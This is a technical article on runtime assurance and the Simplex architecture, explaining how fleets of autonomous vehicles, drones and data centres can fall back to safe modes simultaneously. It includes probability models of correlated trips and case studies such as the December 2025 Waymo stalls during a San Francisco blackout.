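# Correlated fallbacks in autonomous fleets and between opposing runtime assurance systems

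## How runtime assurance switches a machine to a verified fallback

Runtime assurance is a method for operating a machine whose main controller has not been proved safe. A monitor watches the machine and, when danger is near, switches control to a simpler, verified controller. The term "fallback" covers both this switch and the behaviour that follows it. A machine trips when it meets the condition for a fallback.

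Engineers usually prove the method safe for one machine, but operators run hundreds of them. Suppose a dust storm hits a city with 500 driverless cars that run identical software, and each car must stop if its sensors can no longer detect the road. All 500 stop at once, many of them in traffic lanes. Real fleets have halted in similar ways.

None of these cars has malfunctioned. A technician would find every sensor, monitor and brake working to specification, with no faulty part to replace, and each car would pass its safety test again the next morning. Breakdowns also tend to happen at different times, so an operator can handle them with a few tow trucks. Cars that follow the same rule and encounter the same stimulus fall back together, which is called correlated fallback.

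A related problem arises when two hostile forces both use such machines and one side's fallback triggers the other side's monitor. The fear is that this could cause a flash war, in which automated systems start or escalate fighting faster than people can intervene. Most of the theory concerns cooperating machines, and most recorded incidents are civilian, so conclusions about opposing forces are largely inferences from those cases.

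### The Simplex architecture

The classic form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, partly to solve an industrial problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described factories that kept outdated control software because one bad update could stop production. Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote did not help, because the old version would outvote an upgrade installed on a minority of the computers, while an upgrade installed on a majority would win the vote even if it had a bug.

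They solved this by pairing two controllers that behave differently and letting the new one run only while the trusted one could still recover the machine. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Audience members could put any bug they liked into the balancing program without making the control worse. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, cited the Boeing 777 as a working example of the same principle. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that have more than 25 years of service. The aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can keep stable.

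A Simplex system has three parts. The advanced controller does the job well but lacks a safety proof; it may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. The baseline controller is simpler and verified, but performs less well. The decision module chooses which of the two drives the machine, and repeats the choice at fixed intervals called control periods. The advanced controller needs monitoring because new autopilots can fail. A YFQ-42, a prototype drone meant to fly alongside fighters, crashed in April 2026 because of a glitch in a newly designed high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

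The decision module distinguishes between admissible and recoverable states. An admissible state breaks no safety limit at present. A recoverable state is an admissible state from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but no brake can stop it in time. The set of recoverable states depends on the baseline controller, and better brakes make it larger.

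In each control period the system then works as follows.

1. The advanced controller issues a command.
2. The decision module works out where the machine could be one period later.
3. If every such state is recoverable, the command goes through. If not, the machine trips and the baseline controller takes over. This is the forward switch.
4. While the baseline controller is in charge, the decision module tests a stricter condition, and it gives control back when that condition holds. This is the return switch.

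The proof of safety is by induction. The machine starts in a recoverable state, and in each period either the advanced controller's command or the baseline controller keeps it in a recoverable state. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without redoing the proof.

The condition for switching back has to be stricter than the condition for switching to the fallback, or the machine will flip back and forth between controllers. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, look one period ahead when deciding whether to switch to the fallback and several periods ahead when deciding whether to return, so the machine can't switch to the fallback again for at least that many periods. Other designs latch, meaning the fallback stays in control until a separate release condition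 is met. In some, that condition is a human operator's decision.

Even the baseline controller need not be verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) moved the checking to run time in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The baseline controller proposes a recovery plan and the decision module checks it. If a new plan fails the check, the machine can carry out the last plan that passed. This is useful when a machine's best available fallback is a neural network.

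### One vehicle and a wall

A vehicle drives straight at a wall at speed v. Its baseline controller only brakes, at a constant rate a. The vehicle needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so its state is recoverable if the distance d to the wall is at least v²/2a. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 40 metres. The difference d − v²/2a is a simple control barrier function, a function that is non-negative in recoverable states.

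A vehicle that tripped at exactly 40 metres would be cutting it too fine, because the decision module looks only once per control period. Call the period T, and let A be the hardest acceleration the advanced controller can command. Before the next check the vehicle may travel vT + AT²/2 and reach a speed of v + AT. It must still be able to stop from there, which requires

d > (v + AT)²/2a + vT + AT²/2.

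Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

d > v²/2a + (A/a + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

The first term is the braking distance and the second is the margin for one control period. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used this condition in a computer-checked proof that a robot which accelerates only when the condition holds, and otherwise brakes, never hits a stationary obstacle. With T = 0.1 seconds and A = 2 m/s², the numbers come out like this:

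| Speed (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Margin for one period (m) | Trips below (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 2.8 | 42.8 |
| 30 | 90.0 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

For example, a vehicle approaches a wall at a steady 20 m/s, and its checks happen to fall 46, 44 and 42 metres away. It passes the check at 44 metres and fails the one at 42, which triggers the fallback. Braking takes 40 metres, so the vehicle stops 2 metres from the wall. If the advanced controller had accelerated between the last two checks, the vehicle would have stopped about 1.2 metres from the wall.

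The same vehicle shows why the condition for returning control needs care. Its spare distance stays at 2 metres while it brakes, but the margin it needs shrinks as it slows. At about 14 m/s, 2 metres is enough again and the trip condition no longer holds. If the decision module returned control then, the advanced controller could speed up towards the wall and trip the switch again. If the return condition requires ten times the required margin, control comes back at about 1.3 m/s, when the vehicle has nearly stopped.

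### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 5. The vehicle still switches to its fallback 42 metres from the wall, brakes as hard as it can, and hits the wall at about 12 m/s. The decision module worked as specified, but the proof was based on braking at 5 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it.

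*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a Simplex system stays safe only if the baseline controller and the decision module execute correctly. Sha and colleagues had already offered protections against this danger in 1995, including giving the safety software priority on the processor so that a runaway advanced controller could not starve it of computing time.

Engineers write such conditions in an assume-guarantee contract, which guarantees that a component behaves safely as long as its surroundings meet stated assumptions. For the vehicle, the assumptions are that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², that acceleration never exceeds 2 m/s², that a check happens at least every 0.1 seconds, and that the wall stays where it is. The guarantee is that the vehicle never touches the wall. If a wet road reduces braking below 5 m/s², the guarantee no longer applies, so hitting the wall would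 not break the contract.

Contracts let engineers prove that a system has a property by proving things about its parts. If one component guarantees the property whenever p holds, and another always ensures p, then the two together guarantee the property. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied this to a small ground rover that must never run out of power. When the battery falls below a threshold, the rover's mission planner switches to its baseline controller, which sends the rover back to the last power station it visited. This is safe only if the trip back uses no more energy than the trip out, and the navigation component ensures this only when it is running its own baseline controller. Navigation must therefore switch whenever the planner does. Phan and colleagues drew the design rule that all the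 baseline controllers, running together, must still satisfy the safety properties of the whole system in case every component has to switch, which a single designer can check within one machine.

A guarantee also covers only the property that somebody proved. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car whose route planner gave faulty orders, such as skipping a required checkpoint or crossing a restricted zone. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards caught none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission in about 44% of runs and entered restricted zones at a rate of 0.31, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also checked the mission raised success to 73%. The test was a modest simulation, and a monitor would naturally miss faults it wasn't built to detect. But people tend to hear "verified"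 as "safe in general", even though a car can enter a restricted zone without violating its collision guarantee.

### Three fallbacks compared

The best-documented fallback in military service is the pull-up of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on the F-16 fighter. The pilot is the advanced controller. The system continuously predicts the path a recovery would take and activates when that path, plus a safety buffer, meets the terrain. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

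The designers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. It does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and began a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon fit it to its own F-16s.

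A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop. This simplifies proofs because a stationary car stays stationary, which makes the recoverable state easy to describe, but other vehicles may still hit it. Mitsch and colleagues distinguish passive safety, under which a robot may be in a collision only while stationary, from a stricter version in which it also leaves others room to avoid it. Passive safety permits a robot to stop right in front of a vehicle that cannot brake in time. The stricter version requires a gap of V²/2b + τV, where V is the other vehicle's speed, b its braking rate and τ its driver's reaction time. For a driver travelling at 20 m/s who brakes at 5 m/s² after one second, the gap is 60 metres. Their proofs concern ground robots, but the same calculation applies to a car that stops in a traffic lane.

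Many drones fly home when they lose their radio link, even though the aircraft itself may be in no physical danger. The return takes minutes, passes through airspace that others may be using, and assumes a working position fix, a clear route and enough battery. The most similar verified fallback is the rover's return to its power station, but the rover's energy guarantee does not carry over to the air. A drone with an airspeed of 15 m/s that flies out with a 5 m/s tailwind covers the ground at 20 m/s on the way out and 10 m/s on the way back, so the return takes twice as long. Fixed-wing aircraft can fly a holding circle instead, but this still uses fuel.

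The three systems also differ in how likely nearby machines are to switch to their fallbacks at the same time. Auto GCAS responds to one aircraft's own path towards the ground, so two F-16s several miles apart will seldom need it in the same second. The car responds to road conditions, which every car in the district may share. The drone responds to the loss of its radio signal, and a single jammer can cut off every drone in range.

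A proof for one unit relies on assumptions about its surroundings. It assumes that a wall stays still, for example, and doesn't cover the road behind a car or the air above a drone. It therefore doesn't establish what happens when the surroundings consist of other units that have just tripped on the same event. Nor does it cover surroundings that include the machine of an opponent who has made no commitments about its behavior, and whose own monitor may trip in response.

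## Correlated fallback: definition and probability

Correlated fallback can arise from a shared stimulus, rule or resource. Engineers have methods for the similar problems of independent false alarms, common-cause failures and cascades, but those methods tend to miss correlated fallback.

Monitors sometimes trip when nothing is wrong. If each of 500 cars has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, and the alarms are independent, the operator can expect about five a day and fewer than a dozen on more than 99% of days. *Orbital Data Centers* is not the full title of the relevant paper, so the citation is given in full here: *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) does a similar calculation for a data centre in orbit that checks 100,000 sensor channels every second. To keep false alarms to one every ten days, each check may err only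 about once in 86 billion tries. An engineer can calculate this strict target because the errors are independent. Turyshev warns that independent reliability is not enough, since a software update or a shared power line can take out several units at once.

Common-cause failure is a closer match. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires that two or more components fail, degrade or have a deficiency that would make them fail when needed. This must happen within a set period, inside the established component boundary, and through a single shared cause and coupling mechanism. The 500 cars that stop in a dust storm share a cause, but none has a deficiency, so the event would not meet the NRC's definition.

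*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the "safety of the intended function", a field of safety engineering concerned with whether a system is safe when it works as designed. Older methods assumed that it was. Correlated fallback belongs in this field, and here the danger depends on how many cars stop, since a stop that is safe for one car is dangerous for 500. Correlated fallback can also overlap with common-cause failure. If a bug in the shared monitor stopped every car on a clear day, the event would be both.

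In a cascade, one unit's fallback causes others to fall back. For example, a stopped car blocks a lane, and the car behind it stops because it finds no legal way round. Joe Magerramov's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems*, published by AWS, makes the same distinction for servers. In a correlated failure, several components fail from one underlying cause, whereas in a cascading failure, the loss of one component puts more load on the next. The test is whether the other cars would have stopped if the first had stayed in the depot. They would have in a correlated fallback but not in a cascade. Many real events mix the two.

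### Where the correlation comes from

The simplest source of correlated fallback is a shared stimulus, such as weather, a power cut or a jammer. Distance protects against this, because a storm over Phoenix does not affect a car in Atlanta.

Systems that share software and thresholds respond to a common stimulus in the same way. Suppose every car in a city stops when visibility falls below 50 metres. When fog reduces visibility from 51 metres to 49, the whole fleet stops. If the thresholds ranged from 30 to 70 metres, the thickening fog would stop the cars a few at a time. Magerramov describes a similar effect among servers that run identical software with identical limits. A load balancer spreads work evenly across them, so a surge that pushes one server over its limit tends to push the others over as well.

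When a shared service fails, it can affect machines that are far apart at the same time. The slides *Cloud outages fast and slow* describe how, in October 2025, the directory entry that other systems used to find one of Amazon's databases in Northern Virginia became empty. Cars that switch to a fallback when they lose contact with a cloud service are exposed to the same kind of failure, and could stop together in a dozen cities even in clear weather.

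Machines can also fall back on the same resource. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage at Amazon's retail website around 2001. Each web server kept shipping times in a cache, a local store of recent data, and queried the central database if its cache failed. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, every server queried the database directly, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses stopped worldwide because they used the same database. Disabling one cache in a test would not have revealed the fault, which appeared only when many caches failed together. The software engineer Marc Brooker (2019) made the general point that systems that fall back to a central controller produce sudden bursts of traffic during correlated failures, which are rare.

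Amazon's engineers concluded that they should make the main path more reliable and almost never use fallbacks. A fleet under runtime assurance is less able to follow that advice, because its main controller is the part that nobody has proved safe. For vehicles, the shared resource may be a team of remote operators, a landing pad or a stretch of airspace.

### A one-factor model

The standard model of this kind of risk comes from banking, where a recession can push many borrowers into default at once. Oldrich Vasicek derived the probability of a given number of defaults in a 1987 memo for the credit-risk firm KMV. *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991) added the formula for a very large portfolio, and *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002) set out its properties. The same mathematics works for a fleet if units tripping replace borrowers defaulting.

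Give each unit i a score for the day:

X_i = √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·e_i

M represents the condition that all units share, such as the weather, and e_i represents unit i's own circumstances, such as dirt on its sensors. M and every e_i are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A unit trips if its score falls below a threshold c. The correlation ρ runs from 0, where only individual circumstances matter, to 1, where only the shared condition does. The square roots keep each score standard normal whatever ρ is, so the chance that one unit trips depends only on c. For a 1% chance, c is −2.33.

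Once M is known, the units are independent, and each trips with probability

p(M) = N((c − √ρ·M)/√(1−ρ)),

where N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At ρ = 0.5 and on an ordinary day, with M = 0, each unit has a 0.05% chance of tripping. At M = −2 the chance is about 10%, and at M = −3 it is 39%. It reaches one half when √ρ·M equals c, which happens at M = −3.29. In a large fleet, the share of units that trip is very close to p(M), so the probability that at least half the fleet trips is N(c/√ρ).

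If each of 100 independent units has a 1% chance of tripping on a given day, the probability that at least half trip on the same day is about 6 × 10⁻⁷². In a large fleet of correlated units, that probability is 0.0005 at ρ = 0.5, or about once every five and a half years, and 0.007 at ρ = 0.9, or about once every 140 days.

| ρ | Average share that trips | Share on the median day | Share exceeded one day in 1,000 | Chance that half the fleet trips |
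|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.7% | 8% | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.05% | 42% | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 1% | practically none | 97% | 0.007 |

These figures are for very large fleets. For smaller ones, Vasicek's correction replaces ρ with ρ + (1−ρ)/n, where n is the number of units. For 100 units at ρ = 0.5, it raises the chance only from 0.00050 to 0.00053. Above ρ = 0.5 the distribution becomes U-shaped, so the most likely outcomes are that almost no units trip or almost all do.

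The average stays at 1% at every level of correlation, because correlation only moves trips from ordinary days to rare bad ones. With 500 cars and ρ = 0.5, the correlated and independent fleets both average five trips a day, but the correlated fleet has none on more than half of all days, so it looks better on an ordinary day. The risk therefore cannot be inferred from reliability figures for single units. An operator could test each car for a million miles, measure the 1% precisely and learn nothing about ρ.

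Comparing pairs of cars helps, but the correlation between them can look small enough to dismiss. In one of Vasicek's examples, with a 1% default rate and ρ = 0.4, the share of defaults has a standard deviation of 2.77%. If defaults are read as trips, this implies a correlation of only about 0.08 between two cars' actual trips. Yet if one car trips, the other has about a 9% chance of tripping too, compared with 1% if the cars were independent. On the worst day in 1,000, nearly a third of the fleet trips. That share is 11 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.1 for a normal distribution.

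### Common shocks among software agents

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve system proved related results about fleets of AI agents, programs that take actions such as trading or changing code. They consider agents that all run on the same underlying model. Each agent's harm is the sum of its own errors and a shock that hits every agent at once. Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm over the worst days.

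Suppose an agent's own errors cause an average of 1 unit of harm a day, and a shock that causes 100 units of harm per agent occurs on 1% of days. The average daily harm per agent is 2 units. Shock days make up a fifth of the worst 5% of days, so the average harm per agent over that worst 5% is 0.2 × 100 + 1 = 21 units. In a large fleet the individual errors average out, but the 21 remains however many agents the operator adds, because the shock affects them all.

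Nagaraj and Lee then let the agents react to each other. If each agent passes on a fraction λ of its peers' average harm, total harm grows by a factor of 1/(1−λ), which is 2 at λ = 0.5. This makes a common shock worse, but without a shock it only raises the everyday level of harm and creates no extreme days.

The exception is a fleet whose agents follow each other more closely under stress. Suppose λ is 0.2 on calm days and 0.8 on stressed ones. An agent whose own errors cause a loss of 1 unit then loses 1.25 units on calm days and 5 on stressed ones, as does every other agent. This happens even if each agent runs on a different model and no shock hits them directly, so varied software does not fully protect the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that λ rises under stress a conjecture, because no experiment has tested it. The evidence they cite from calmer conditions is mixed. In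 a replay of a trading experiment, language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals, but models told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when that was profitable.

Their theorems are about software. Extending them to vehicles is an inference, but a fairly natural one, because a car may well become more cautious when the cars around it have stopped.

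### How far a cascade spreads

Let R be the number of further fallbacks that each fallback causes on average. One initial trip causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on. For R below 1 the expected total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1−R).

The expected total is 2 at R = 0.5, 5 at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95. If a common stimulus trips the first 20 units at once, the expected total at R = 0.8 is 100.

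Nagaraj and Lee use a standard result for random networks, in which R is the number of neighbours each unit has multiplied by the chance that a fallback spreads to any one of them. When R is above 1, each round of fallbacks tends to be larger than the one before, and the cascade can keep growing, though it may still die out by chance in the first few rounds. A cascade that takes off reaches a share S of the fleet, where S = 1 − e^(−RS). If a stopped car affects four others on average and each of them stops with probability 0.2, R is 0.8 and one stop leads to about five in total. If the probability is 0.3, R is 1.2 and S is 31%. Most single stops still die out, but about three in ten set off a cascade that stops around 157 cars in a fleet of 500.

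Such a cascade can spread faster than people can stop it. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes overloaded servers crashing in one cluster, after which the system sends their traffic to other clusters and overloads those too. This can happen within a couple of minutes because software redirects the traffic so quickly.

### The queue for help

If 300 cars ask for help at the same moment and 30 remote operators each take one minute per request, the last cars get their answers after ten minutes, and the average wait is five and a half minutes. The same 300 requests spread evenly over a day would use less than 1% of the operators' time, and hardly any car would wait. Average workload is therefore a poor measure of the risk of long waits when many cars ask for help at once, just as average reliability is a poor measure of the chance of a mass stop.

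The wait grows quickly if new requests keep coming. If 20 more arrive each minute, the operators reduce the queue by only ten a minute and need half an hour to clear it. If more than 30 arrive each minute, they never catch up.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how to staff a teleoperations centre when requests arrive in batches. In their model, each batch comes from a single car, which sends several operators different versions of what might happen next, but the mathematics also covers many cars asking for help at once. They proved that when batches and staff grow in proportion, the queue still rises in sudden jumps and drains between them, however large the centre becomes. Ordinary call centres need proportionally less spare staff as they grow, because independent callers average out, but a centre whose batches grow with the fleet loses that advantage.

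Operators staff their fleets on the assumption that few cars will need help at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the driverless-taxi company had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in requests during a San Francisco power cut created a backlog. Cars can wait on the ground, but drones returning to a landing pad must stay in the air until it is free. If 40 drones return at once to a pad that can land one a minute, the last must circle for about 40 minutes, and its battery may not last that long.

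### What the models leave out

The one-factor model gives every unit the same trip probability and every pair the same correlation. Differences between units may not matter much. Vasicek compared the formula with a simulation of a real bank's 479 loans, which varied widely in size and risk and depended on fourteen common factors, and found a reasonably good fit for large losses. A more serious worry is that people may misjudge ρ. Nagaraj and Lee note that credit researchers found defaults clustering more than the known common factors could explain, which implied an unobserved factor. The model also assumes that the trip probability is fixed and known. Kupiec points out the same assumption for loans in *A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk*. But a software update can change a fleet's trip probability overnight.

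None of the models accounts for where the cars stop, although fifty cars stopped at one junction can block an ambulance and fifty spread across quiet streets are a nuisance. The cascade formula holds R constant, although R may rise as each stopped car leaves less room for the others. The queue example leaves out repeat requests from cars that are already waiting. All three models treat the initial event as random, but an opponent with a jammer can choose when and where it happens.

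Operators could estimate ρ and R from logs that give the time, place and reason for every trip across a fleet, but a young fleet may not yet have had a day when many vehicles tripped together. Outsiders have even less data. Seven driverless-car companies answered US senator Ed Markey's questions about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

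## Fleets that fell back together: documented cases

Operators rarely publish their fallback logs, so outsiders learn about correlated fallback mainly from incidents that block streets or disturb power grids. The best-documented cases come from a driverless-taxi fleet in San Francisco and the electricity grids of Virginia and southern California. A mass stop in the Chinese city of Wuhan was widely reported but still has no official explanation. Even less public information is available about military cases.

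### Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation led to a blackout across nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights in the affected districts went dark, some as early as noon. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses its passenger service, that 829 of its cars drove in the area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

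All of these cars followed the same rule. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. If it cannot tell whether it is safe to proceed, it may ask a remote agent for confirmation and wait for the answer. Waymo adopted these requests as a precaution early in its deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages. In Simplex terms, the wait is a fallback that latches until a person replies.

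For about five hours the rule caused no notable trouble, and over the day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. At around 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume and the replies slowed. Waymo gave no reason for the jump. The sun set a few minutes before five, so darkness may have led more cars to send requests, but this is a guess. Waymo later reported having about 70 remote agents for its whole fleet. Even if all of them had served San Francisco, each would have had up to twelve cars to look after.

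Some of the waiting cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo had started recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had also lost power. At 5:55 p.m. it suspended its service, told the fleet to pull over and park, and began returning the cars to their depots in waves.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, nearly two per car. In more than 96% of them, the car resumed driving by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion and behind other stationary vehicles, so part of it probably reflects a cascade, in which cars stopped because others had. Waymo did not publish a breakdown.

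*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. One car blocked traffic outside the substation, and firefighters had to move it to make room for more crews.

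Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers trying to get cars moved called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Reports of blocked roads peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so the suspension did not clear the streets quickly. SFMTA cautions that its staff were busy with the emergency and probably missed many incidents, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars.

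Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Police1 that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure".

Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo director told city leaders at a hearing that cars in that region can then cross dark junctions without asking anyone (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the requests that created the backlog, but it also makes the fleet depend on one message. If staff send it late, the cars will presumably go back to asking.

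The repair covers only dark signals. In July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge while idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The shared stimulus was gridlock rather than a blackout, so a blackout message would not have helped.

### The regulators' response in California

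California's regulators appear to have published no finding on what went wrong in December. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that, after Waymo mishandled a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. San Francisco similarly asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size.

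In August 2026 CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state, after asking the company how it protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco blackout. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. The findings and orders in CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed that September, do not mention the blackout. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, but over construction zones and a police traffic break, according to Nusca's *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026).

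The DMV's April 2026 rules, which it had been drafting since 2024, apply more directly to mass stops. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet. Companies must now report when a car becomes immobilised and whether several of their cars did so at once. Previously, the DMV had learned of such events from social media and the news, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

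Those reports would still miss most of the 1,593 stops in December, because they cover only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. Only about 60 of the stops would count, since nearly all ended with the car moving off by itself. The CPUC does collect figures on two-minute stops, but Waymo treats them as confidential and released the December total as an exception. The public data therefore won't show how often a whole fleet waited.

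### Baidu in Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across Wuhan. Local police blamed a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation, Reuters (2026) reported. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. No later official finding is known.

Both the stimulus and the shared rule are therefore uncertain. According to EVMagz, Apollo Go's customer service staff mentioned "network abnormalities". Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a cloud communication problem or a software flaw had activated a "safe stop". Neither account is official.

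The cars stopped on streets and elevated highways in many parts of the city. A local hazard such as fog or a blocked junction would more likely have stopped them in one district, which suggests the cause was something all the cars had in common, perhaps a central service or a piece of software. A lost connection, a faulty update and a mistaken central command would all look much the same from the street, so the locations don't show which was responsible. The event was a correlated fallback if the cars lost contact and stopped as designed, and it was also a common-cause failure if a bug stopped them.

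Whatever the cause, the cars stopped where they were. Some stood in the middle lane of ring roads with their hazard lights on while traffic passed on both sides (The Next Web, 2026). One video appeared to show a collision, though police reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that the outage stranded passengers for hours. The cars may still have satisfied passive safety, because they were stationary.

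Apollo Go suspended its service across the city and then resumed it gradually. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that Chinese regulators stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide. As long as the cause is unknown, outsiders cannot tell whether any repair addressed it.

### Data centres in Virginia, 2024 to 2026

Events on power grids are easier to reconstruct because instruments record them to the millisecond. The units here are data centres, whose protection works much like a Simplex system. A data centre normally runs on grid power, and a monitor switches it to its own batteries and generators when the voltage looks wrong.

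At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a high-voltage line and caused a short circuit. Protection equipment disconnected the line, and automatic switches reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grid. Each time, the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for about a twentieth of a second. The protection equipment cleared every fault correctly.

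Many data centres count such dips, and a typical setting switches a site to backup power after three within one minute. The site then stays on backup until somebody reconnects it by hand. Applying that setting to NERC's timestamps gives the following.

| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3 (trips) |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 |
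| 5 | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 |

Data centres accounted for all of the lost demand, which totalled about 1,500 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a very large nuclear reactor. About 1,260 MW of that left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

The count never exceeded four, so sites set to disconnect after five dips would have stayed connected. The utility could also have prevented the trips by delaying the reclosing attempt that caused the third dip, and all later attempts, by 45 seconds, which would have kept the count below three. NERC attributes most of the loss to this interaction between the reclosing sequence and the counting rule.

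The loss of so much demand raised the grid's frequency to 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and its voltage to 7% above normal. Operators switched off equipment that supports the voltage, and the frequency settled in about four minutes. The grid was never in serious danger, but a larger loss of the same kind happened later.

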